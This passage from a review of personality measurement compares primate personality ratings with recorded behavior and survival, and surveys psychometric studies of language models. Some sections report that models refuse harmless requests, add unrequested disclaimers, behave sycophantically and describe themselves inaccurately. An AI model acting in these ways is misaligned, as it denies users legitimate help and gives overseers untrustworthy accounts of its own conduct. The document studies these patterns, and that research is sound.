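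For neuroticism, the correlation was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. By the equation above, the bias accounts for (1 + *r*)/2 of the systematic variance, or 9 percent in people and 84 percent in models. Across the five traits, its share was 9 to 16 percent in people and 81 to 90 percent in models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out lowered the correlations only slightly.

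The same problem affected 24 other questionnaires and tasks about risk. In one task, a respondent chooses between two lotteries labeled A and B. A model that always picks B will look fond of risk if B is always the riskier lottery. Across all 29 measures, the fewer reverse-worded or otherwise reversed items a measure had, the more consistent the models' answers looked (a correlation of −.95, versus −.41 in people). On measures with almost no such items, the models' reliability was between .85 and .96, which researchers would normally take as good evidence of a trait.

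Some models leaned toward agreement and others toward disagreement, so training to please users probably doesn't fully explain the bias. The bias averaged .23 in the ten proprietary models and .48 in the open ones, compared with .09 in people. It mostly cancels out of the final score on a balanced questionnaire, so the models' Big Five scores might still contain small real differences. Meyer and colleagues do not conclude that models have no dispositions.

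In *Personality Without Persons*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) studied far more models, 244 from 49 families. They compared five Big Five questionnaires and found that the items suited language models well enough only after adaptation. Even with the best questionnaire, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores. Four of the five traits were also nearly indistinguishable, with correlations of at least .92. A correlation of .92 means that two traits share about 85 percent of their variance, so a model's score on one of the four nearly determines its scores on the other three.

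Agreeing with every statement or giving socially desirable answers could cause such a collapse. Zierahn and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants and found that it shifted scores toward desirable traits. This training could merge the traits only if it moved some models further than others, because an equal shift in every model would change the averages but not the correlations.

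Models can still be distinguishable when their share of the variance is 3 percent. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found that model identity explained a substantial part of the variation, and that repeated runs contained stable information about the model. The share depends on what else varies in the data. If nearly all models score high on agreeableness and low on neuroticism, differences between traits make up most of the total variance, and the models' share is small. Analyzing each trait separately could give a much larger share from the same answers.

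Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for a common pattern beyond the Big Five. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, emotion, values and well-being. One dimension accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance in the questionnaire scores, and the next for 12.0 percent. Scores on 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first dimension, positively or negatively, at a strength above .50.

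Plisiecki and colleagues named it the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims human experiences. They had people rate 289 of the items. Models at one end of the dimension tended to agree more with statements about inner life and less with socially desirable ones. Asking models to answer as a typical human reduced the disagreement between them on some items, and a score weighted toward those items correlated .86 with the dimension. Models from the same company could score very differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.52 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.54.

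The item ratings explained only 22.1 percent of the variation in how strongly items related to the dimension, so most of its meaning remains unclear. The researchers also built each questionnaire score from the strongest pattern in the models' answers instead of using the standard scoring key, which makes it easier for one response tendency to dominate. They had no human sample to show how large the first dimension would be in people.

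### Why the results can differ

A correlation between two traits describes a population, and the studies used different populations. Suppose four personas played by one model and three models without personas get these scores on the same questionnaire.

| Subject | Extraversion | Conscientiousness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona: sociable and organized | 5 | 5 |
| Persona: sociable and disorganized | 5 | 2 |
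| Persona: shy and organized | 2 | 5 |
| Persona: shy and disorganized | 2 | 2 |
| Model A | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Model C | 4.5 | 4.6 |

Sociability and organization correlate at zero across the personas and at 1.00 across the models. Descriptions of people can combine the two traits in any way, and a model has read about all the combinations. Models without personas differ because of their training, and both scores may rise together if some companies train harder than others for a helpful, cheerful assistant.

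Serapio-García and colleagues could therefore be right that GPT-4o distinguishes the Big Five when it plays different people, even if Zierahn and colleagues are right that the Big Five do not describe how models differ from one another. A researcher could test this explanation by giving many models the same balanced questionnaire, with and without the same set of personas. If the traits separated across personas within each model but not across the models' answers without personas, the choice of subjects would explain much of the conflict.

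The Big Five may also be the wrong traits for comparing models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote items about model behaviors, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. The answers of 25 models formed five dimensions, and one of them, guardedness, was almost unrelated to the others. The dimensions looked distinct within one format, but when Contreras asked about the same tendencies in both direct statements and short scenarios, the models' rankings in the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07).

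Outside raters agreed better. Contreras had 151 people and three judge models rate samples of the models' replies on the five dimensions. The people's and judges' ratings correlated .51 on average, ranging from .25 for deference to .63 for guardedness. These correlations compare ratings of the same trait, so they are evidence of convergent validity. Discriminant validity would also require people's ratings of guardedness, for example, to correlate more highly with the judges' ratings of guardedness than with the judges' ratings of verbosity or boldness.

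## Do ratings match independently recorded behavior?

Ratings of apes and monkeys correlate moderately with their recorded behavior. In two studies that recorded behavior in many situations, the average correlations were between .35 and .56, although ratings of some traits did not correlate with any recorded behavior. Raters may also see differences between males and females that do not appear in the animals' behavior. Language models' ratings of themselves are much less informative. In a study of 25 models, these self-ratings were almost unrelated to people's ratings of the models' replies, except possibly for wordiness.

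### Separate observers and behavior chosen in advance

Suppose a keeper rates ten chimpanzees for boldness and then times how long each one takes to touch a new object. If the keeper thinks one of them is bold, they may count a hand near the object as a touch. The rating and the time would then agree partly because one person produced both. A fair test needs a separate observer who doesn't know the ratings and a keeper who rates the animals without seeing that observer's records.

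The researcher must also decide in advance which behavior belongs to which trait. Six rated dimensions and 20 recorded behaviors give 120 correlations, and about six of these will be significant at the 5 percent level even if the ratings are unrelated to behavior. Someone who looks through all 120 can usually find a few that seem to make sense. Uher and Asendorpf describe three primate studies as exploratory, including one of chimpanzees by Pederson, King and Landau (2005). These studies compared rated dimensions with many single behaviors and found low to moderate associations.

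*Rating vs. Coding in Animal Personality Research* studied ten animals. With so few, a correlation between ratings and recorded behavior has to reach .63 to be significant, so a study of that size would usually miss a real but moderate one.

### Why a total is a better criterion than one act

A bold chimpanzee may be slow to touch a new object one morning because it is tired or because another chimpanzee is in the way. Such chance influences partly cancel out when the researcher adds up many acts, which was also the argument in the reply to Mischel.

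Suppose a boldness rating correlates *a* with each single act and the acts correlate *r* with one another. The rating's correlation with the total of *k* acts is then

*a*√*k* / √(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *a* = .25 and *r* = .20, the results are as follows.

| Acts in the total | Correlation with the rating |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | .25 |
| 5 | .42 |
| 20 | .51 |
| 100 | .55 |

The rating is the same in every row, but its correlation with behavior more than doubles because the total measures boldness better than any single act does. Each additional act raises the correlation by less than the one before, and the correlation can never exceed *a*/√*r*, which is .56 in this example. The low correlations with single behaviors in the exploratory studies are therefore not good evidence that the ratings were poor.

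It also matters whether the acts come from different situations. Repeating one test 20 times gives a precise measure of behavior in that test, but the trait may be much broader. According to Uher and Asendorpf, primates' behavior is only weakly to moderately consistent from one situation to another. Twenty sessions with the masked stranger at Leipzig Zoo would show which apes are aggressive to masked strangers, so a keeper who had rated the apes' general aggressiveness might seem wrong.

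### Keepers' ratings and recorded behavior in great apes

Uher and Asendorpf used the same Leipzig apes to compare ratings with behavior. They had chosen the behaviors for each trait by reviewing the biological literature on the four species. Observers coded more than 120 hours of video and watched the groups for another 240 hours. When a second person independently recorded a fifth of the sessions, the average reliability was .96.

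Ten keepers rated the apes, four or five per ape. They used 17 adjectives, such as "curious", and 34 descriptions of acts, such as touching new objects for a long time. They rated every ape twice, about five weeks apart, and the researchers averaged the two sets of ratings. The keepers did not attend the recording sessions, except for a few who helped with a test. The table shows six of the 17 traits.

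| Trait | Rated acts and recorded behavior | Adjective and recorded behavior | Rated acts and adjective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friendliness to youngsters | .76 | .67 | .88 |
| Dominance | .73 | .61 | .88 |
| Curiosity | .72 | .55 | .68 |
| Anxiousness | .69 | .12 | .21 |
| Friendliness to other apes | .63 | −.06 | .00 |
| Vigilance | .33 | −.15 | .69 |
| Average of 17 traits | .56 | .35 | .71 |

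The keepers' ratings of acts matched behavior better than their adjective ratings did, partly because many of the rated acts were the same ones the observers recorded. An adjective covers a much wider range of behavior. A keeper who calls an ape curious may be thinking of how it watches visitors, which none of the tests measured.

The friendliness results show that a correlation can be low because keepers and researchers mean different things by a word. The researchers measured friendliness to other apes by how much an ape groomed and sat in contact with others. The keepers knew which apes did this, since their ratings of these acts correlated .63 with the records, but the apes they called friendly were not the ones that groomed most. Ratings of "excitable" correlated .42 with signs of arousal in strange situations, such as a sudden noise, but only .07 with arousal before feeding. The keepers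 apparently took the word to mean one kind of excitement, although the questionnaire didn't specify one.

Uher and Asendorpf also tested whether the rated acts accounted for the link between adjectives and behavior. For dominance, the adjective correlated .61 with recorded behavior, but the correlation fell to −.10 when they held the ratings of acts constant. This is what we would expect if keepers first notice that an ape takes food from others and then conclude that it is dominant. Only seven of the 17 traits had strong enough correlations for this test, and six of them showed the same pattern.

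The keepers gave both kinds of rating in the same session, however. A keeper who thought an ape was dominant could have relied on that opinion to answer the questions about its acts, and the correlations would look much the same. The study also had only 16 to 20 apes for each comparison, so a correlation had to reach about .47 to be significant.

Some evidence suggests that the keepers' agreement came from watching the apes. They agreed more about traits that are easier to observe at the research center. The correlation between how observable a trait was and how well the keepers agreed about it was .63 for adjectives and .67 for acts. Gossip would not obviously produce this pattern, though keepers may talk more about what they can see.

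### The case that ratings carry the raters' biases

Eight years later, Uher was much more critical of ratings. For *Observations versus assessments of personality*, Uher and Visalberghi (2016) collected ratings of 150 capuchin monkeys from 49 people at nine institutions. They recorded behavior at one of these, a primate center in Rome, in 15 tests and two group situations. A monkey that took part in everything was observed for about 31 hours within 60 days. Thirteen people rated the Rome monkeys, and three of them also recorded behavior, so the two methods were not completely separate.

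The researchers again collected ratings using adjectives and descriptions of acts. Averaged over 20 traits, the two kinds of rating correlated .39 and .38 with recorded behavior and .73 with each other. This time, rating acts had no advantage. Ratings of aggressiveness to other monkeys correlated strongly with behavior (.77 for acts and .81 for the adjective), but ratings of competitiveness (−.03 and .01) and vigilance (−.12 and −.06) did not match it.

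Uher and Visalberghi argue that much of the mismatch comes from stereotypes. The raters described males and females differently on 12 of the 20 traits. For example, they saw males as more competitive, curious, persistent and impulsive, and as less anxious. Recorded behavior showed a clear sex difference for only two traits, aggressiveness to other monkeys and dominance. The raters put males 1.3 standard deviations below females on anxiousness, but in the tests males were more anxious by about half a standard deviation. Younger monkeys behaved more impulsively than older ones by 2.0 standard deviations, but the ratings showed almost no difference between the age groups.

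Their second argument concerns what the questionnaire items mean to raters. A year after the ratings, six of the raters described how they understood each item. Only 54 to 61 percent of the words and phrases they used referred to the trait the researchers had in mind. One item asked how often a monkey is quickly on the spot when there is food. The researchers meant it to measure interest in food, but raters also described such a monkey as dominant, active or fearless. Another item was about jumping at the grate when someone stands in front of the cage. Some raters thought this showed that the monkey was bold, and others thought it showed that the monkey felt threatened.

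Uher and Visalberghi also object to the numbers used in ratings. An observer who records two threats in an hour has made a count that another observer can check. A rater who answers "often" has not given a number, and "often" for threats may mean far fewer times than "often" for eating. Uher and Visalberghi conclude that ratings measure what people think of the animals and cannot replace observation.

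### What defenders of ratings can reply

Simine Vazire and colleagues defended ratings in 2007, and Gosling and Olson (2008), in *Animal Personality*, concluded that ratings are generally superior to behavior codings. People who have known a monkey for years have seen it in situations that a two-month study never includes, which is one reason to take this view. If a rating and a behavioral record disagree, the record may be the poorer measure of the trait.

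Among the monkeys in Rome, single behavioral measures had an average retest correlation of .60, compared with .74 for ratings of acts and .77 for ratings on adjectives. A defender of ratings could argue that the raters had averaged out day-to-day changes in the monkeys' behavior, while Uher and Visalberghi say that the raters exaggerated how stable the monkeys were. Retest correlations can't distinguish between these explanations, because a rater's private opinion also stays the same from one month to the next.

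Recording more kinds of behavior did not solve the problem either. In the capuchins, the number of measures in a total was almost unrelated to the total's internal consistency (a correlation of .17, which was not significant), although we would expect totals with more measures to be more consistent. Some of the acts the researchers had grouped under one trait may not have belonged together.

Behavioral tests with the same name can also measure different things. Alecia Carter and colleagues reported in 2012 that the results of two behavioral tests of boldness barely agreed. An animal may readily try strange food but keep well away from a snake. This limits how well any rating can match both tests. If two tests are uncorrelated, a rating that matches both equally well can correlate at most .71 with each, and a rating that matches one perfectly must correlate zero with the other. A researcher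 who had used only that other test would conclude that the raters knew nothing about boldness.

Experienced observers' ratings can match animals' behavior in a particular test, in the wild as well as in captivity. In wild chacma baboons, ratings of boldness correlated positively with how boldly the same animals responded to a novel food. But the match depended on how the researchers divided the animals into categories, and it does not show that the ratings would also predict responses to a predator.

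The evidence of sex stereotypes is also limited by a small sample. The comparison in Rome involved 11 males and 16 females, so a difference had to be about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant. The sexes may have differed moderately in several behaviors without the study detecting it. But the small sample would not explain why the ratings and the records gave opposite results for anxiousness, or why the raters missed the impulsiveness of the younger monkeys.

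Even if the raters relied on stereotypes about sex, these are very unlikely to have produced the overall match with behavior. Males and females behaved similarly on most traits, so a monkey's sex predicted little about its behavior, and a false stereotype would have lowered the correlations. The average correlation of about .39 therefore suggests that the raters knew something about the individual monkeys.

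The raters' varied descriptions of the items are also weaker evidence than they first appear. For the items about acts, Uher and Visalberghi asked what type of monkey would behave this way more often than others. A rater can understand what it means to arrive quickly at food and still think that dominant monkeys do it most. A rater also doesn't need an exact number for "often" to compare monkeys on one item. The rater only has to use "often" for monkeys that do something more than those described as doing it "sometimes". The objection is stronger when researchers compare scores on different items or from different raters.

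### Twenty-five models describe themselves

Studies of language models usually compare behavior with self-reports, and the two often disagree. One possible reason is that human questionnaires ask about the wrong traits. Contreras tested this explanation with the 300-item questionnaire written for language models. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation. Their scores on the five dimensions were very consistent, with correlations of at least .965 between the first 15 runs and the other 15.

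To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 everyday requests. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which let a model express firm opinions without requiring it to. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 replies. Each of three judge models rated every reply except those from its own company's models. The 151 human raters gave 906 ratings of a sample of 300 replies, with a median of 37 ratings per model. People and judges scored each reply they read on all five dimensions.

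| Dimension | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging) | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference (staying in scope and withholding judgment) | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse) | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness (originality and firm opinions) | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
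| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles and offers of more help) | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The people and the judges could see differences between the models, but the models' self-descriptions mostly did not match them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as a little less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average.

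Verbosity was the exception, with a correlation of .40 between self-report and human ratings, but this estimate is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. An analysis that compared the models separately on each request gave somewhat better evidence, with an average correlation of .22 that was significantly above zero.

Contreras also measured the replies without raters. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote, .26 with its disclaimers and .35 with its offers to continue. People's ratings of verbosity correlated .44 with the number of words, and the judges' ratings correlated .87. The judges seem to have treated verbosity as almost the same as length, while people also considered something else, perhaps whether the extra words were useful.

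Counting words or phrases has problems, as do behavioral tests in animals. Contreras counted phrases associated with refusal as a measure of guardedness, but people rated the models that used more of them as less guarded (a correlation of −.42). The requests invited caution more than outright refusal, and the list may have picked up polite ways of avoiding a question. Contreras therefore did not use this count to judge the self-reports.

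### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation can mean that two measures have little in common, or that one of them contains a lot of random error. The *correction for unreliability* estimates what the correlation would be without this error. In theory,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second measure).

The square root is the ceiling on the observed correlation, the same limit that applied to the chimpanzees' retest correlations.

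Contreras estimated the reliability of the human ratings by repeatedly dividing each model's ratings into two random halves and checking how well the halves agreed across the 25 models. For verbosity, the reliability was .31 for the human ratings and .99 for the self-reports, so the highest correlation to expect between them is √(.31 × .99), or about .56. Dividing the observed correlation of .40 by this ceiling gives a corrected correlation of .71.

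For guardedness, correcting for random error in people's ratings changes the correlation between those ratings and the models' self-reports only from −.14 to −.18. The ratings had a reliability of .62, which limits the correlation to a maximum of about .78. Random error in the ratings can't explain why the self-reports failed to match them. The other corrected correlations were .26 for responsiveness, .14 for boldness and −.18 for deference.

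When reliability is low, a corrected correlation depends heavily on the reliability estimate. The corrected correlation would be about .90 if the true reliability of the verbosity ratings were .20, but about .57 if it were .50. The correction also carries over the uncertainty in the observed correlation of .40, so the corrected value of .71 is not good evidence that models rate their own verbosity accurately.

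The same formula allows a rough comparison with the animal studies. In Leipzig, the keepers' average adjective ratings had a reliability of about .79, and the recorded behavior, averaged over both periods, had a reliability of about .87. The ceiling on their correlation was therefore about .83, and correcting for it raises the average correlation from .35 to .42. For the keepers' ratings of acts, the correction raises the correlation from .56 to about .70. In the capuchins, a similar calculation raises the correlations of .38 and .39 to a little over .50. The five corrected correlations for the models' self-reports average .15.

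These figures are approximate because they use average reliabilities for many traits. The criteria also differ, since Contreras compared self-reports mainly with ratings of replies, whereas the animal researchers compared ratings with recorded acts. The correction removes only random error, so it would not help if all the keepers shared a mistaken belief about males.

### When judge models agree with self-report

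Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings. A researcher who used only judge models would have concluded that models describe their own responsiveness fairly well.

When Contreras controlled for reply length, formatting and exclamation marks, the correlation between the judges' ratings and the self-reports rose to .67, so long or enthusiastic replies probably don't explain the agreement. Training may instead have given the models a common representation of how a helpful assistant sounds, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they judge others.

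The difference between .53 and .18 was significant (*p* = .04), but this was one of several possible tests, and the result would not have survived correcting for tests of all five dimensions. The judges also rated more than eight times as many replies as people did, so their averages contained less random error. Contreras had reported a stronger result before correcting a scoring error and now calls the pattern suggestive.

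### Asking about one task instead of a broad trait

A questionnaire may also fail to predict behavior because it is too general. People's stated intention to exercise next week is a better predictor of whether they will than their conscientiousness score. Kocielnik and colleagues cite average correlations of about .47 between people's intentions and their behavior, while correlations between broad traits and specific behavior rarely exceed .20.

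Several of the same researchers had measured broad traits in an earlier study, *The Personality Illusion* (2025). Pengrui Han and colleagues found that models answered personality questionnaires coherently, but their answers did not predict their choices in behavioral tasks. The models answered the questionnaire and did the tasks in separate conversations, so the mismatch could have come from the broad questions, the separation, or the models themselves.

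Kocielnik and colleagues varied the questions and the separation in their experiment with 11 models and four tasks. The honesty task measured how consistent a model's stated confidence was, and the implicit bias task measured whether it linked social groups with stereotyped words. The models answered Big Five items and questions about each task, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in the card game. The researchers did not tell the models to act consistently with their answers.

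When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the Big Five trait that best predicted behavior on each of the first three tasks correlated with it at only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations between Big Five traits and behavior, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and two of those were in the wrong direction. Answers to the questions about the task predicted behavior much better than the Big Five traits did.

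| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations with personas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .38 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .09 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | No clear change |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | −.63 |

When a model answers a questionnaire and has its behavior tested in the same conversation, it can read its answers before it acts. A model that has just written that it will resist pressure may resist it for that reason. For sycophancy, the correlation between answers and behavior disappeared when the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation. Using separate conversations is more realistic, because people do not usually give a chatbot a questionnaire before they use it.

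Self-reports about honesty still predicted behavior in a separate conversation fairly well, but results varied greatly between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive average correlation across the four tasks. Qwen 235B's average fell from .72 to −.14.

Implicit bias had a stable correlation in the opposite direction, with stronger stated intentions to avoid bias accompanying more stereotyped behavior. Kocielnik and colleagues had expected this because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show a similar pattern, and they counted it as agreement with their theory. The self-reports contain information about behavior here, but taking them at face value would lead to the wrong conclusion.

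Giving the models personas did not restore the link between self-report and behavior. The personas made the self-reports more consistent, but the correlation with behavior fell for honesty and stayed close to zero for sycophancy. Models that had lost their positive correlation in separate conversations did not regain it. If a company gives its chatbot a cautious character, the chatbot may reliably describe itself as cautious without taking fewer risks.

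This study compared settings and personas within each model, while Contreras compared different models. A model's self-report could predict changes in its own behavior and still be useless for choosing between models.

### Testing outside raters of language models

We cannot infer how accurate outside raters are from the failure of self-report. A keeper rates an ape after watching it for years, which is different from a model answering questions about itself. For language models, the nearest equivalent to the keeper is a person or judge model that has read many of a model's conversations.

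In Contreras's study, people's verbosity ratings correlated .44 with the number of words in the models' replies, or about .79 after correcting for unreliability and assuming the word count has no random error. This is encouraging, but the raters had read some of the same replies that Contreras counted, so it shows that they noticed how long the replies were, not that they could predict how the models would answer other requests. Huang and Hadfi's observers also rated conversations they had just taken part in.

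A test like the one in Leipzig would separate the two. Raters could read each model's replies to ten of the requests, without seeing the model's name, and rate its verbosity and guardedness. Other people would record acts the researcher had chosen in advance, such as giving an unrequested warning or declining part of a task, in the replies to the remaining ten requests. The researcher would check that two coders agree about these acts, and could then compare how well the models' self-reports and the outside ratings predict the records.

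The test would also need more models. Contreras estimates that about 50 would give it an 80 percent chance of detecting a true correlation of .40, which is roughly what the capuchins' raters achieved. Models from the same company are often similar, so the test would probably need more than 50.

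## Do ratings predict what happens later?

Ratings of animals have predicted some later events, including which chimpanzees would take part in touchscreen tasks three years later and which male chimpanzees would live longer. However, studies of gorillas and chimpanzees link different traits to survival, and raters may have been responding to an animal's health. The closest studies of language models compare ratings or self-reports with the behavior of the same version of a model, and do not test whether a rating still holds after release or further training.

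### Why the order of events matters

*Predictive validity* is the match between a rating and a later outcome. Many researchers consider it the strongest criterion, for two reasons. First, a keeper who rates a chimpanzee in 2010 cannot have been influenced by what it does in 2013. If researchers instead record behavior at about the same time as the rating, the keeper may already have seen that behavior, or the animal may have been in an unusual mood for both measurements. Second, some outcomes need no judgment. A computer can record which picture a chimpanzee touched, and a zoo can record the date it died.

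A rating that predicts a later outcome does not show that the keeper judged the trait correctly, because the rating may reflect other things the keeper knows that also predict the outcome. Suppose keepers describe each of 100 chimpanzees as lively or quiet, and a researcher finds that a larger share of the quiet ones die over the next 15 years. The keepers may have described some chimpanzees as quiet because they knew those animals were ill.

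| | Rated lively | Rated quiet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Young | 4 of 40 died | 1 of 10 died |
| Old | 6 of 10 died | 24 of 40 died |
| All | 10 of 50 died | 25 of 50 died |

Chimpanzees rated as quiet died two and a half times as often as lively ones, but liveliness made no difference to the death rate within either age group. The ratings predicted death only because old chimpanzees are quieter and more likely to die. Before attributing an outcome to a trait, a researcher has to show that the rating still predicts the outcome among animals of similar age, health and rank.

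### Macaques in new situations

Capitanio (1999), in *Personality Dimensions in Adult Male Rhesus Macaques*, tested whether ratings predict behavior in situations the raters had not judged. The ratings described males living in half-acre cages and formed four dimensions: sociability, confidence, excitability and equability. Capitanio compared these with the males' behavior up to 4.5 years later, in situations that included tests in individual cages, small stable and unstable groups, pairs, and sessions watching videotapes.

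More sociable males tended to have more friendly contact with others, and more confident males were more aggressive. Equable males were less aggressive and more passive. Excitable males behaved somewhat inconsistently, which Capitanio thought might reflect strong reactions to anything new.

The change of situation makes this a better test than a long interval alone. If a male had seemed sociable only because of the company in his old cage, his rating should not have predicted how he behaved with new partners. But four dimensions and many behaviors produce many correlations, and some will look meaningful by chance. Sociability was also strongly related to how many relatives a male had in the group where he was born. Capitanio took this as a sign that early life affects the trait, but it also means that a researcher might have predicted some of the later behavior from family records alone.

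### Chimpanzees at a touchscreen

*Chimpanzee intellect* (Altschul, Wallace and colleagues, 2017) studied 19 chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. Two or three keepers or researchers had rated each animal in 2010, three years before the experiments began. The chimpanzees could approach or leave a touchscreen whenever they liked, so the researchers could measure both participation and performance.

In the first experiment, a chimpanzee had to choose the correct one of two rows of shapes to get food. Eleven chimpanzees took part and eight did not. The participants had been rated 1.67 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 1.19 higher on openness than the nonparticipants. Among the participants, the more conscientious chimpanzees were an estimated 16 times less likely to drop out, but this estimate is very imprecise (95 percent confidence interval from about 3 to 90).

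Conscientiousness also predicted accuracy, but not after the researchers controlled for the date of each trial, which they used as a measure of practice. Chimpanzees rated as more conscientious apparently did better because they had continued with the task for longer. The rating therefore predicted persistence, but there was no good evidence that it predicted ability.

The results for openness were different. In the second experiment, the chimpanzees saw a photograph and had to pick it out from a pair half a second later. More open chimpanzees were more interested in the task and more accurate, although the interval for accuracy barely excluded zero. In the third experiment, they pressed buttons that played musical sounds, and the researchers eventually stopped giving food. More open chimpanzees then spent longer at the screen. More conscientious ones approached it more often but did not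 stay longer, perhaps because they were checking whether the food had come back.

The three experiments used the same 19 animals, so they don't independently confirm one another. The researchers also tested six traits against many outcomes. In 11 of their analyses, 20 of the 66 possible links between a trait and an outcome were significant, while chance would produce about three if the tests were independent. That is too many to dismiss, but any single link could still be a false positive. The ratings also came from an earlier study of how these chimpanzees responded to cognitive research, so the raters may already have known how the animals behaved in it. A keeper who had seen a chimpanzee enjoy a touchscreen might have rated it as more curious for that reason.

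Researchers also disagree about what the conscientiousness ratings measure. Michael Minkov doubts that the trait has been convincingly identified in great apes. *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, a reply to Minkov, cites a study in which people were rated on the ape questionnaire. Ten of the questionnaire's items formed a dimension that matched standard measures of human conscientiousness, and seven of those ten also mark the trait in chimpanzees. The ratings predicted participation whatever the dimension is called, but the comparison with hardworking students holds only if the ratings measure conscientiousness.

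### Which chimpanzees lived longer

*Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* (Altschul, Hopkins and colleagues, 2018) used ratings of 538 captive chimpanzees in five countries. Keepers, researchers and others who knew the animals made the ratings between 1993 and 2010. Over the 7 to 24 years after the ratings, 187 chimpanzees died.

The researchers reported *hazard ratios*, which compare the risk of death at a given age between animals whose scores differ by one standard deviation. A ratio of 1 would mean the trait made no difference. For agreeableness in males, the ratio was .61 after adjusting for age at rating. If 5 of every 100 males with average agreeableness die in a year, about 3 of every 100 similar males who score one standard deviation higher will die. The table gives the age-adjusted ratios with 95 percent confidence intervals.

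| Trait | Prediction for higher scores | Males (216) | Females (322) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness | Longer life | .61 (.42 to .89) | 1.24 (.84 to 1.82) |
| Conscientiousness | Longer life | 1.19 (.79 to 1.81) | .98 (.70 to 1.38) |
| Dominance | Shorter life | .99 (.72 to 1.37) | 1.05 (.82 to 1.35) |
| Extraversion | Longer life | 1.01 (.65 to 1.57) | 1.02 (.66 to 1.57) |
| Neuroticism | Longer life | .93 (.66 to 1.31) | .93 (.72 to 1.19) |
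| Openness | Longer life | 1.06 (.78 to 1.46) | .82 (.66 to 1.02) |

Only agreeableness in males has an interval that excludes 1. The difference between the male and female results for this trait is also unlikely to be due to chance (*p* is about .01, judging by the intervals), though the researchers had not expected the effect to be limited to males.

More conscientious people tend to live longer, but conscientiousness made no clear difference to how long chimpanzees lived. The intervals around the chimpanzee estimates are too wide to rule out a modest effect. Altschul and colleagues suggest that conscientious people live longer because they look after their health, which captive chimpanzees have little chance to do.

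### Gorillas and a different trait

An earlier study, *Extraversion predicts longer survival in gorillas* (2013), linked longer survival to a different trait, extraversion. Weiss and colleagues followed gorillas from 42 zoos for 18 years (Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund, *Outgoing Gorillas Live Longer, Says New Study*, 2012), and 119 died (Nature World News, *Extrovert gorillas live longer*, 2012). Of the four traits rated (extraversion, dominance, neuroticism and agreeableness), only extraversion predicted survival. Its hazard ratio was .688 (Altschul, *Chimpanzee personality and its relations with cognition and health*, doctoral thesis, 2017).

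Nature World News may have misread this ratio when it reported that extraverted gorillas lived more than 30 percent longer. A 31 percent lower risk of death at each age lengthens life by less than 31 percent, because the risk rises steeply as animals get old. If the risk doubled every eight years, gorillas with a ratio of .688 would reach a given level of risk only about four years later.

The chimpanzee study did not find the same link with extraversion. Its pooled results for males and females give an interval of about .75 to 1.38, which excludes an effect as large as the gorilla estimate. The two species might really differ. Altschul and colleagues point out that one or two male gorillas usually control mating in a group, while chimpanzees of both sexes mate with many partners. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and Tara Stoinski, who worked on the gorilla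 study, described explanations of the gorilla result as speculation.

Other health outcomes are also hard to predict. *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates*, a review of ten years of research, lists a study of rhesus macaques that measured four traits. Two were related to the number of injuries, but none were related to the number of illnesses.

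### Age, illness and rank

Age can distort a survival study in different ways, depending on how the researcher measures survival. In the example of lively and quiet chimpanzees, the researcher counted deaths during a fixed period, and age made the quiet ones look short-lived. Comparing ages at death might have made them look long-lived instead, because an animal that keepers first rate at 40 has already survived to 40.

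Altschul and colleagues counted each chimpanzee's survival only from the age at which it was rated. They counted animals still alive at the end of the study as survivors up to that point. They also compared each score with the typical score for that age, so an adolescent did not seem unusually open just because adolescents are more open than adults. Before this age adjustment, openness had a hazard ratio of .77 in females, with an interval of .59 to .99. After it, the ratio was .82 and no longer significant. Nature World News reports that in gorillas, the link between extraversion and survival did not depend on age, sex, rearing or the number of times an animal had moved.

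Illness is harder to rule out as an explanation for the link between extraversion and survival. Gorillas scored high on extraversion when raters described them as sociable, playful and active, and as less solitary and slow. A gorilla in the early stages of heart disease might be slow and keep to itself, so a keeper could give it a low score because it was already ill. The chimpanzee analysis controlled for sex and for whether an animal was born in the wild, but not for its health when it was rated. Researchers could test this explanation by leaving out all deaths in the first two or three years after the rating. If illness produced the link, the link should then become much weaker.

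The researchers had no records of the chimpanzees' rank either, but they included rated dominance, which tends to rise with rank, in the same analysis as agreeableness. This makes it less likely that agreeable males lived longer only because of their rank, although a rating is an imperfect substitute for a record of who gave way to whom.

### How many links the researchers looked for

Testing six traits separately in each sex gives 12 chances to find a link. If none of the traits mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be 46 percent. The interval for male agreeableness implies a *p* value of about .01, but a strict correction for 12 tests would require a value no higher than about .004.

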